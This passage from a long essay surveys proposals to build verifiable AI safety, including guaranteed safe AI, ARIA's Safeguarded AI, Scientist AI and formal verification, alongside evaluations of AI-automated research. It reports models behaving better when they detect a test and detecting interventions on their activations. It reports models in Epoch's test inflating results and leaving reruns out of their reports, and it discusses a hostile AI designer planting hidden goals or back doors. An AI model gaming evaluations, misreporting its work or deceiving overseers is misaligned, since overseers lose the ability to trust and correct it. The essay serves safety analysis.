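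That improvement is hard to interpret, because the newer models also said more often that they were being tested. A model that behaves well only when it detects a test would produce the same result as one that has really improved. In 2025 Anthropic tried to address this by suppressing activity inside Claude Sonnet 4.5 that seemed to represent being tested. The model then misbehaved somewhat more in certain tests. This is one of the most useful things interpretability has done, since watching behaviour alone can't solve the problem.

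In October 2026, METR, a group that evaluates AI models, assessed Anthropic's claim that, as of July, its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing goals of their own. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause one. It gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards or its efforts to train good behaviour. It called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and wasn't confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk.

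From examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, METR also concluded that the company's monitoring was weaker than outsiders could tell. Anthropic could improve its monitoring without changing how it builds models, but it would still be difficult to rule out bad goals, because there is no reliable way to read a trained network's goals.

Neither investigation compared Claude with a designed machine of similar ability, because nobody has built one. A designed machine that wrote its own rules, as Eurisko did, would need much of the same testing. But METR's main reason for reassurance, that the models are not yet capable enough, will weaken as they improve unless people also get better at understanding them.

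## Proposals to build safety in from the start, 2023 to 2026

METR could not rule out dangerous goals in Anthropic's models, partly because nobody can reliably read the goals of a trained network. From 2023, several groups proposed working around this problem by surrounding trained networks with parts that people design and can check. These plans all still use trained networks somewhere, whereas MIRI had once hoped to replace gradient descent altogether.

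### Guaranteed safe AI

The most general plan comes from a group of 17 researchers led by David Dalrymple, of the British government's research funding agency ARIA, and Joar Skalse of Oxford. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, describe a family of systems with three parts around the AI:

- **A world model** describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect its surroundings.
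- **A safety specification** describes, in the terms of the world model, which effects are acceptable.
- **A verifier** produces a proof that the AI meets the specification if the world model is right, or at least an upper limit on the probability that it won't.

Like MIRI's researchers in 2014, they think testing alone can't give enough confidence. They point out that OpenAI's evaluators spent months on ChatGPT, yet users found ways around its safety rules within a day of its release. They also note that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and that engineers with a better theory cut the rate to below 0.4% a decade. But bridge builders could use a well-tested science of forces and materials, and nothing comparable exists yet for the effects of a general AI.

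### A proof about a water tank

A small example shows what such a guarantee involves. A controller has to keep the water in a tank between 0 and 10 units. At each step it can add water, and then 0 to 2 units drain away. It adds 2 units when the level is 5 or below, and nothing otherwise.

The world model is one line: new level = old level + amount added − amount drained, with the drain between 0 and 2. The specification is that the level always stays between 0 and 10. The verifier has two cases to check:

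| Level before the step | Water added | Level after 0 to 2 units drain |
|---|---|---|
| From 0 to 5 | 2 | From 0 to 7 |
| Above 5, up to 10 | 0 | Above 3, up to 10 |

In the upper row, the 2 units added make up for the most that can drain, so the level can't fall, and it can't rise above 7. In the lower row, the level can't rise, and it falls by at most 2. A tank that starts a step in range therefore ends it in range, so a tank that is in range at the beginning stays in range after every step. No number of tests could establish this, because the drain can vary in infinitely many ways.

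Now suppose that 3 units can drain at each step. If the level starts at 5 and the controller adds 2 units each time, the level falls to 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0, and the tank runs dry on the sixth step. The proof is still correct, and a proof checker would still accept it, but it is about a tank with a smaller drain. Adding 3 units instead of 2 would make the rule safe again, since the level would stay between 0 and 8 after a step from the upper row. But somebody would first have to discover the larger drain, and they couldn't do that by rereading the proof.

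The controller could also be a neural network that nobody understands. Before each step, the verifier would check the network's proposal against every possible drain. If the network proposed adding 2 units at level 9, the verifier would refuse, because the level could reach 11. It would also refuse a proposal to add nothing at level 1. After a refusal, the system could fall back on the simple rule, which always provides a safe action. This is why Dalrymple and colleagues don't mind how people produce the main AI or whether it can be interpreted.

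A guarantee can also allow for doubt about the world model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a property proved for n steps holds in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is 1 in 10,000, this lower bound is about 90% over 1,000 steps. At one step a minute, 1,000 steps take less than 17 hours, so even a very good model gives a weak guarantee over a year. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore want a monitor that compares the world with the model while the system runs. A monitor on the tank would detect the first time 3 units drained, often with several steps left to switch to a backup.

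### How much of it people would write

Dalrymple and colleagues rank the options for each of the three parts by rigor. World models range from a trained simulator that nobody can interpret, through cause-and-effect models that experts have fully audited, to models proved to follow from the laws of physics. Specifications range from the intuitions of human judges to a complete account of everything people want. Verifiers range from improvised tests to a proof short enough for a person to follow.

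People would choose the specification and the method of checking. Training would produce the main AI and, in any complicated setting, much of the world model. A language model might write the world model as a probabilistic program, which is ordinary code that also handles uncertainty, and people could read and correct it.

The plan assumes that a world model is easier to understand than the AI that acts in the world. The rules of chess, for example, fit on a page, but nobody can write down how to play well. Those rules describe everything in the game's world, though, while a household robot's world includes the people in the house. A model of them could be as hard to understand as the robot's own network.

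### Programs that carry their own proofs

In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) went further, proposing to keep neural networks out of most powerful systems once the networks had finished learning. Max Tegmark is a physicist at MIT, and Steve Omohundro has worked on AI safety since the 2000s. They argue that neural networks' strength is learning, because gradient descent can calculate how to improve every parameter, while nobody can calculate a gradient for a Python program. After training, in their view, a network is only one way of carrying out an algorithm, so people could replace it with ordinary code that does the same job and comes with a proof that it meets a specification.

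Tegmark and Omohundro suggest two ways of getting the code. A language model could write it, or a second AI could study the trained network and extract the algorithm. Nanda's team did something like this extraction by hand for the small network that adds on a 113-hour clock. Nobody has done it for a language model, and a program containing as much knowledge as one would still be enormous. Tegmark and Omohundro admit that an AI might need to be at AGI level before it could turn all its knowledge into code, which may be too late.

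Proofs are hard to find but easy to check. A program of only 300 lines can check any proof in Metamath, a large library of formal mathematics. Splitting a proof into parts makes the search much easier. A proof made of 40 yes-or-no choices has about a trillion candidates, but two halves of 20 choices, searched separately, have only about two million in total.

Under the plan, chips would also run only programs with the right proofs, and DNA synthesisers and drones would reject unproved instructions. A terrorist group that wanted an AI to design a virus, a laboratory to make it and drones to spread it would then face a check at every stage. People would keep control of the specifications, with help from AI. The algorithms would come from training, as would most of the programming and proving.

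Tegmark and Omohundro call provably safe systems the only path to controllable AGI. They reason that a computer has a finite number of states, so if a safety property has no proof, there must be some way to violate it, which a sufficiently powerful hostile AI may find. This is right for an exactly described machine. But a true property may have a proof far too long for anyone to find, so the lack of a known proof doesn't show that a system is unsafe. The argument also doesn't show that anyone can describe the relevant machines, laboratories and people exactly enough for a proof to help.

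### The British programme

Dalrymple designed the largest public test of these ideas, ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme, which began in 2024. Its original aim was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees in areas such as power grids. He hoped this would persuade people to release powerful AI only through a "gatekeeper" that checked what it proposed to do.

The programme has since changed course twice. In November 2025 it cancelled a competition to fund a team that would train specialised AI to use its tools. Dalrymple explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that every leading model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected, so he thought general-purpose models would soon have most of the necessary skills anyway. In the revised plan of May 2026, *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann says the programme put the £18 million set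 aside for the team into tools instead. Ammann also judges that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper has become less likely, and the plan gives priority to making society more resilient.

Nora Ammann now directs the programme and Dalrymple advises it. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the £59 million programme has dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems. It is spending £22 million on eight cybersecurity projects, whose aims include containing AI agents and protecting code on Android phones. Earlier projects continue. In one, a team interviewed more than 80 people in the drug supply business and built mathematical models of how medicines reach patients. The programme is due to finish at the end of 2027.

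People are designing its modelling languages, its proof checker and the software for human review of specifications. Trained models will do most of the searching, often for a certificate, a compact mathematical object that is hard to find but easy to check. In the tank proof, the range from 0 to 10 is a certificate because once somebody proposes it, checking a single step is enough. For a neural network that controls a power grid, a second network might have to learn the certificate.

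The new plan is more likely to produce something useful by 2027, but it is less of a test of guaranteed safe AI. A formally verified firewall, Dalrymple's favourite first example, would protect a water company from hackers without making the hackers' AI any safer. Ammann acknowledges that even if nobody has to trust AI agents blindly, their usefulness in this work depends on how aligned and reliable they are.

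### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning and a co-author of the 2024 plan, has worked mostly on a different part of the problem. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) argue that the danger comes from combining great intelligence with agency, the ability to pursue goals in the world. They propose a "Scientist AI" that explains and predicts but has no goals of its own. Its world model generates theories that could explain the data, and its inference machine uses those theories to estimate how probable an answer is. Scientists could use it for research, and developers could use it to check the actions of other AI systems.

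The estimate is supposed to account for every plausible theory, not just the most likely one. Suppose a laboratory's AI agent proposes an experiment, and the limit on the risk of serious harm is 1%. One theory has a probability of 90% and implies a risk of 0.1%, while another has a probability of 10% and implies a risk of 20%. The combined risk is 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 20%, or about 2.1%, so the guardrail blocks the experiment. A system that relied only on the most likely theory would have allowed it.

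Both parts of Scientist AI are trained networks. People design the division between them, the limit on risk and, above all, the training objective, whose single best solution is the correct probabilities given the data. Bengio and colleagues expect more computation to bring the system closer to this solution and so make it safer, whereas more computation tends to make agents more dangerous. Their hard guarantee applies only as computation grows without limit, so it doesn't bound the error of a network of any actual size.

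Bengio founded a non-profit organisation in Montreal, LawZero, in 2025 to build the system. Its research has since concentrated on two requirements for the training. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) sets them out:

- **Contextualization.** The training data must distinguish a fact from somebody's claim. The statement "this drug is safe" on a company's website becomes "the company wrote on this date that the drug is safe". Whether it really is safe is a separate question, which the Predictor, the part that makes the estimates, has to answer from all the evidence.
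- **Consequence invariance.** Training must not favour a Predictor because of what happens after people use its predictions. Otherwise a forecast that a bank will fail could earn a reward by starting the panic that makes it fail.

A Predictor trained this way should be "honest" in the sense that its answers depend on the data and its initial assumptions, and never on the effects those answers might have. The paper gives only a semi-formal argument for this, and it lists requirements for contextualization without providing a finished algorithm. Researchers still have to work out how to apply contextualization to trillions of tokens of text that mix claims with facts.

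*AI Safety* (2026) describes how the Predictor would work with an agent. Separate software receives a goal, makes a plan and proposes actions, and the Predictor estimates the benefits, harms and uncertainty before anything important happens. The combination is an agent, so its safety depends on the Predictor being right about the plans the agent chooses. Even if the Predictor wrongly passes only one in 1,000 harmful plans, and its errors are independent, an agent that submits 1,000 harmful plans has a 63% chance of getting at least one through. Bengio and colleagues accept that a malicious user could turn the Predictor itself into an agent by repeatedly asking it what to do next and reporting the results.

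LawZero has also studied existing models. According to its research summaries, language models with 8 to 32 billion parameters can detect when someone has blanked out or added noise to part of their internal activity, and can often identify the affected sentence perfectly. Developers sometimes make such changes during training, so a model might learn to recognise when it is being trained. The result is also a reason for caution about tests like Anthropic's, which suppressed a model's apparent awareness of being tested, because the model could detect the suppression and infer that it is being tested.

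Scientist AI was still under development in mid-2026. LawZero (2026) announced in July that the chipmaker NVIDIA had donated computing power to train and evaluate Scientist AI's core components at scale. Until that evaluation produces results, no one can tell how accurate an honest Predictor would be compared with an ordinary language model.

### Minds with parts that people can check separately

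*NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues, 2024) surveys ways that studying the brain might make AI safer, since people are the only known general intelligences and usually cope well with unfamiliar situations. Psychologists already have small probabilistic models of how people reason about objects or one another's intentions. One of the paper's proposals is to build better cognitive architectures by scaling up these models with probabilistic programming and large trained networks.

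One part of such a mind might work out what a person wants. Suppose a robot assigns a 30% probability to someone entering the kitchen for a drink and 70% to her passing through to the garden. She then opens a cupboard, which 80% of people who want a drink would do but only 10% of those going outside. The probability that she wants a drink rises to 0.3 × 0.8 ÷ (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.1), or 77%. An engineer can inspect each number and test this part without running the rest of the robot. People would design the parts and how those parts exchange information, and training would supply most of the numbers and the vision system that recognises a cupboard.

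However, checking each part is not enough to check the whole system. The vision system might mistake a medicine cabinet for a cupboard, and the reasoning would then be correct but applied to the wrong object. Nobody can write a formal definition of "looks like a cupboard" for the vision system to satisfy. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest specifying what the whole machine must do instead. For example, a self-driving car must not hit anything, whatever its cameras detect. This helps if the car can stay safe despite some vision errors.

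Mineault and colleagues call many of the proposals they review embryonic. They also warn that copying people would also copy their prejudice and violence, and that a design based only on what the brain computes might leave out details that make the brain robust. The approach is still at the research stage and does not yet compete with language models.

### People, harm and hardware

All these proposals need an adequate description of the world, and critics doubt that anyone can write one. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes Ben Goertzel, whose own Hyperon project is a designed architecture, as "quite unconvinced" that provably safe AGI is feasible. He suspected that any provably safe design would need an impossible amount of computation, and that a revision of physics could make the proof irrelevant.

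Dalrymple and colleagues agree that no readable model will predict people accurately, because a model that did would itself be an AGI. They suggest listing everything a person might do without assigning probabilities, as the tank model does for the drain. Including more possibilities makes the guarantee more reliable but the machine less useful. For example, a self-driving car's model could allow for a pedestrian running in any direction at up to 8 metres a second. That limit would nearly always hold, but in two seconds the pedestrian could be anywhere within 16 metres, so a car that had to rule out any collision could hardly use a street with a pavement.

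This approach is harder to apply to biology. Whether a new molecule is poisonous depends on details of human cells that can't be worked out from physics alone, and a model that allowed for every possible effect would rule out every new drug. A DNA synthesiser that blocks known pathogens is more practical, but its guarantee wouldn't cover unlisted pathogens.

Dalrymple and colleagues have a cleverer reply to people who think the world is too chaotic to model. They argue that an AI can take over only if it can carry out complicated plans reliably, so a world predictable enough for a dangerous AI is predictable enough for a good world model. This argument is weaker than it seems, because an AI needs only one plan that works, while a guarantee has to cover every plan, and people may not be able to read a model that is good enough for the AI's purposes. Their other reply is stronger. Every approach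 to safety makes assumptions about the world, and a written model at least exposes those assumptions to criticism.

People also have to agree on what counts as harm. The tank's specification doesn't cover what is in the tank, so a controller could fill it with sewage and the proof would still hold. A longer specification would rule this out, but no list would settle the disputed cases of "never harm anyone". An easily measured substitute often fails once a capable system optimises for it. Learning the specification from human behaviour doesn't remove the problem, because different sets of preferences can fit the same behaviour, even with unlimited data. The same difficulty applies to LeCun's built-in objectives.

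For narrow jobs, people can write adequate rules, such as a ban on logging in without a valid password, but nobody has a specification that would cover a general assistant in every situation. Bengio's guardrail would take questions in ordinary language, though somebody would still have to choose what harm to ask about and how much risk to accept.

A proof about software assumes that the hardware behaves as described. Attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting the physics of the chips. For example, repeatedly reading one row of a memory chip can change the data in the next row. Tegmark and Omohundro propose proving properties of the hardware as well, and adding sensors that erase secret keys when someone tampers with a device. But they leave proving that the sensors would detect every physically possible attack as a challenge for future research, and even that proof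 would depend on a model of the sensors.

### How far verification has come

The objection that proofs take too much work has weakened most. Programmers had long regarded seL4, the small core of an operating system, as the model of verified software. According to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025), verifying its 8,700 lines of code took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof, or 23 lines of proof per line of code. Ammann notes that seL4 and other verified components withstood sustained attacks by professional hackers in a DARPA programme, including attacks on a helicopter that carried people.

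In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) argued that such work would take little effort with language models, since a proof checker catches their mistakes. The prediction had largely come true within a year. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes how Claude wrote a computer-checked proof of the theorem in 11 days, with 13 million lines of code and 29,500 intermediate theorems. Mathematicians had begun a multi-year project to do the same.

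In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* reported proofs, made with the company Theorem, for 123 open-source software libraries. The libraries already had fuzz tests, which feed a program huge numbers of partly random inputs and report any that crash it. The team turned these tests into statements about all inputs up to a certain size and asked Claude to prove them. The number of possible inputs of up to 64 megabytes has more than 150 million digits, so fuzzing can try only a tiny fraction of them.

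Smith (2026) reports in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* that the proofs came to about 180 million lines. While writing them, Claude found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). One was in libexpat, a widely used library for reading structured text, where certain inputs could make the program write beyond its reserved memory.

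EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains that the guarantees for the "123 verified libraries" cover only 239 test programs built from them, running in a mathematical model of Linux on a RISC-V processor. Each proof shows that the program will finish without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. It doesn't show that the output is correct, so an image library that turned every photograph upside down could pass. It also doesn't cover parts of a library that the test never uses, or faults in a real chip.

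The seL4 proof shows a much stronger property, that the code does what its specification says, so the 20 person-years don't directly measure how much time Claude saved. Anthropic's choice of property also avoided the hardest part of the work, because you can say that a program shouldn't crash without knowing what it is for.

Some recent projects do prove that programs give the right results. Claude proved that the Linux kernel's version of zlib, a compression program, follows its published standard. Microsoft's *Verifying Rust cryptography in SymCrypt, from standards to code* describes proofs that the encryption code the company is writing for Windows and other products matches specifications taken from published standards. Engineers had already written down precisely what compression and encryption programs must do, but no one has done this for a general assistant.

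Even where a precise statement is possible, people have to check that it matches what they meant. Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* reports that most of the human work on a cryptography project went into the definitions and statements, which needed dozens of rounds of review. For a complete protocol, someone may have to read a thousand lines of formal statements. Reviewing the statements was still much easier than checking every argument by hand.

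These proofs make the software around an AI more trustworthy, including the software that could confine it, but none of them is about Claude's own behaviour. Even a verified container wouldn't have stopped Claude Mythos 5 in July, because the testers had left the model connected to the internet.

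## Whether a designed route could still be chosen, 2024 to 2026

People can now prove useful things about narrow programs, but nobody has a designed mind that could replace a trained one. Even if a designed mind would be safer, it is unclear whether anyone could build one before trained systems reach general intelligence. Trained systems already prove new theorems, and the companies that build them have far more money and staff than the groups working on designed minds.

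### Money, people and time

Several projects that leave more to human design have published figures, though they differ in what they cover:

| Project | Money | People |
|---|---|---|
| Cyc, 1984 to 2018 | About $200 million | 65 staff in 2018 |
| MIRI, 2020 | $7.4 million, for all its work | One small team on the replacement for gradient descent |
| ARIA's Safeguarded AI, 2024 to 2027 | £59 million, or about $80 million | Several outside teams |
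| AMI Labs, 2026 | $1.03 billion raised | About a dozen in June |
| Developers scaling up trained models | Hundreds of billions of dollars announced for data centres | Thousands |

Even if "hundreds of billions" means only $200 billion, that is about 200 times what AMI Labs has raised and 1,000 times what Cyc had cost by 2018. The funding gap is wider for a mind that people design entirely, because AMI's machine would also learn nearly everything it knows through training.

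The comparison makes the difference in research effort look larger than it is, because data centres also serve customers and a designed mind might never need so many chips. But investors keep paying for more training because it keeps working, and no designed project has produced comparable results.

Designed projects have also been slow. Cyc's staff were still typing in rules after 34 years. In an autumn 2023 poll, most of MIRI's researchers estimated how long AGI would take, and the median was nine years. At anything like its past pace, the designed route would not get there first, so its supporters need trained AI to slow down or design work to become much faster.

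### Halting training and studying intelligence

In January 2024 MIRI's new chief executive, Malo Bourgon, announced that policy and public communication would probably take priority over research at the institute. MIRI wanted the major governments to agree to halt progress towards AI smarter than people until the science was much further along. In 2000 its founders had hoped to build such AI as soon as possible, because they assumed that greater intelligence would bring greater morality.

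MIRI had changed its priorities for two reasons. GPT-4 and its predecessor were better than some MIRI staff had expected, which made a technical solution in time seem even less likely. Politicians had also taken the danger more seriously than MIRI expected. Chuck Schumer, the US Senate majority leader, opened a Senate forum in 2023 by asking the guests for their "p(doom)", the probability they gave to an AI catastrophe. One person at MIRI disagreed with the new priorities, arguing that the institute was still best at research.

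Whether people can understand intelligence matters to this plan mainly because of what would follow a halt. Yudkowsky and Soares write on the website of If Anyone Builds It that their warning holds either way, since a machine that nobody could ever understand could still kill everyone. But if a mature science of intelligence is possible, people could eventually use it to solve alignment. They think it would be arrogant to claim that scientists a million years from now will know little more about intelligence than people did in 2025, but they also think people today are nowhere near a mature science of it. At the time of MIRI's announcement, both believed that people should first find ways to make humans more intelligent, then leave alignment to those smarter humans.

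That could take a very long time, which is the biggest difficulty with the plan. If better methods each year halved the computation needed to train a dangerous model, a billion-dollar project would cost about a million dollars after ten years, and far more groups could afford it. Governments everywhere would therefore have to restrict research into better methods as well as large training runs, and keep doing so. MIRI's fallback is an "off switch", the legal power and technical means to stop dangerous projects if governments later decide they must.

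In September 2026 US Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. According to their summary, the bill would ban any AI that can "match or exceed human cognitive performance" across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. It would also ban any AI capable of planning and carrying out the disempowerment of humanity. Other advanced AI development would pause until a new federal agency had written rules and begun reviewing models. Individuals who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face a "corporate death penalty".

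This definition depends on what a machine can do, regardless of how people built it. The bill would therefore ban both AGI and superintelligence, whether designed or trained. It could give researchers time to develop a science of intelligence, but Congress would have to change the law before anyone could use that science to build a mind. The agency would also supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as evading shutdown commands, but removing them reliably from a trained network is hard.

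Cappelletti (2026) reported in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that the bill was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. President Trump has also resisted calls for more oversight. The bill had not become law by early December.

### Paying for both

Other people would let training continue but also fund designed systems, much as Clune and Dewey recommended. The case for this is that nobody has shown that a designed mind is impossible, and trying is cheap by the industry's standards. Twenty projects the size of Cyc would cost 2% of $200 billion. If each had an independent 2% chance of success, the chance of at least one success would be about a third. But the chances probably aren't independent, because all twenty might fail for the same reason, such as there being no compact theory to find.

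The main objection to the designed route is that a designed mind would not protect anyone from a trained one built before it. Lack of money may not be the main constraint either, since MIRI's budget had more than tripled in three years by the time its leaders lost hope of replacing gradient descent.

Proof checkers and gatekeepers are a safer investment than whole designed minds, because people can use them with trained systems whichever route succeeds. Funding whole minds would make more sense if a law or a technical limit slowed training.

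### Training, testing and correcting

The leading laboratories intend to keep training models and to make them safe as they go, much as Christiano recommended for AI built by known methods. Under Google DeepMind's 2025 safety plan, developers first train a model to behave well, with other AI systems helping people to judge its work. They then monitor the model and limit its access in case the training failed. Amodei also wants the law to require outside testing.

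This approach deals with machines that people already use, and it gives developers real failures to learn from. It depends on developers noticing dangerous behaviour while a model is still too weak to do lasting harm, and on their corrections removing the cause of that behaviour.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 models have a dangerous goal, and a test catches 90 of them. If the developers discard those 90, 10 of the remaining 910 models are dangerous, or 1.1%. Now suppose the developers instead retrain the 90 until they pass. If this fixes half of them and teaches the other half to hide the goal, all 1,000 models pass and 55 are dangerous, or 5.5%. Retraining models until they pass a test can therefore make the test less reliable, so developers need other evidence that they have not used in training.

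Better models are also harder to test. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure. Competition adds to the problem. Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* points out that companies have a strong reason to take people out of the process, because the first to automate AI research stands to gain a decisive advantage.

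Some employees doubt that their companies should take the risk. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a researcher in OpenAI's Safety Systems group, endorsed the Sanders bill. In a statement quoted by Cappelletti, he said that superintelligence could go extremely well or extremely badly and that "we shouldn't be playing such games."

### Having trained systems do the design

Trained systems might also do the design work. Tegmark and Omohundro proposed this for programs that come with proofs. If a machine could do in a month what took Cyc's staff 2,000 person-years, the slowness of the designed route would matter much less. The laboratories are already trying to automate research, and Altman has said he expects an automated AI researcher by 2028.

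Import AI's *Automating AI Research* (2026) argues that AI has already automated a major part of AI research. It cites METR's estimates that the tasks models complete half the time grew from those that take a skilled person about 30 seconds, for GPT-3.5 in 2022, to those that take about 12 hours, for Claude Opus 4.6 in 2026. But in these tasks somebody has already chosen the problem, and designing a new kind of mind would also take good judgement about what to try.

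Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, measured part of that judgement, the ability to choose experiments and learn from them. They wrote eight research tasks on subjects such as selecting training data, and kept the details secret so that models couldn't learn the answers. The test works as follows:

1. A model or a human expert describes an experiment in words.
2. A second AI model, the same for every contestant, writes the code, runs the experiment and reports the result.
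3. The contestant proposes another experiment, and this continues for up to 40 hours of computing on a single chip.
4. Jaffe and Sherburn compare how much computing the model and the best human attempt needed to reach the same score.

If an expert needs 40 hours to reach a score that the model reaches in 20, the model's multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 had an average multiplier of 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), and each of its attempts cost about a thirtieth as much as an expert's. GPT-4's multiplier was 0.03. The leading models' multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025. The quality of their final results has doubled more slowly, every 14.6 months.

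The models did this well without inventing anything. Jaffe and Sherburn had another model classify 540 final submissions by originality, and it found none with a major component new to the literature. A search of about 1,600 further experiments from the most successful runs also found none. But the human experts' submissions also only tuned, combined or modified known methods, so the tasks may not have required invention.

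For four of the tasks, Jaffe and Sherburn also hid how they scored the results. Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, though four tasks are too few to establish the size of the drop. This result is the most relevant to the designed route because nobody has a formula for how understandable or safe a mind is, and without a score, researchers can't see at once whether an idea has helped.

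Epoch AI asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to invent a way of post-training a model, giving each 3,000 GPU-hours (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). It compared the results with a recent human invention that neither had seen, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, apparently by copying older techniques, and Fable 5's method brought no improvement. Two newer models also failed to match the human method, even though they had probably memorised it.

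Sol and Fable 5 also exaggerated their results by repeating nearly identical training runs and relying on the best scores. If random variation between runs has a standard deviation of one point, a useless method's best score over ten runs will on average be 1.5 points too high. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but mentioned them only in passing in its report, and Sol left its reruns out of its report. A person would have to check everything such a researcher produced.

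Other tests also found weaknesses. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes two case studies in which agents worked on the central questions of unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected the results. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compared more than 90,000 AI research proposals with papers by people in the same fields. The models were better at finding a field's general directions than at turning them into the concrete methods researchers went on to use. But the comparison measures agreement with other researchers, so a brilliant idea that nobody else had would also score badly.

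Research judgement is also hard to test because people disagree about it. Anthropic asked experienced researchers to choose the AI safety proposal they preferred from each of 92 pairs, and estimated that other human researchers would agree with their choices only 77% of the time.

In 2026 AI could carry out a research plan well but could not be relied on to invent a new kind of mind. This may not last. Jaffe and Sherburn put their trend into an existing forecasting model, and its median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation, because real AI research is larger and messier than their tasks. Faster research would also help the trained route at least as much as the designed one, unless the people directing the research chose to focus it on design.

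### A designer that nobody trusts

Even if AI becomes good enough to design a mind, the new mind could have its designer's faults. A model might make mistakes that people miss, hide weaknesses as the models did in Epoch's test, or deliberately give the new mind a goal that serves its own. Reading the code would not always reveal these problems. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, showed in 1984 that a compiler, which translates code into a form a computer can run, can insert a secret back door into a program and build the same trick into new copies of itself, without leaving a trace in the code that people read.

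Checkable proofs answer part of this objection, because people can accept a checked proof even from a model they distrust. But the proof covers only the properties they asked for. Suppose they want a program that sorts a list, and they require a proof that its output is always in order. A program that always returns an empty list would meet that requirement. They could rule it out by also requiring the output to contain exactly the same items as the input, but a program that met both requirements could still send a copy of the list to a stranger.

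Such gaps are much more dangerous with a hostile designer than with a careless one. Suppose one flawed design in 1,000 meets the specification. A careless designer's single mistake will probably be caught, but a hostile designer who can privately try 5,000 flawed designs has a 99% chance of finding at least one that passes.

A proof that a program meets its specification means people don't have to trust the AI that designed the program, but they still have to trust the specification. People can write a good specification for sorting in a few lines, but nobody has one for a mind. If they asked the same AI to write it, they would have to trust the AI again.

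People can use an untrusted designer more safely for parts they can specify almost completely, such as software that confines an AI or shuts it down on command. They would have to write the specifications themselves, including everything the software must not do. They could then use the parts with either a trained mind or a designed one.
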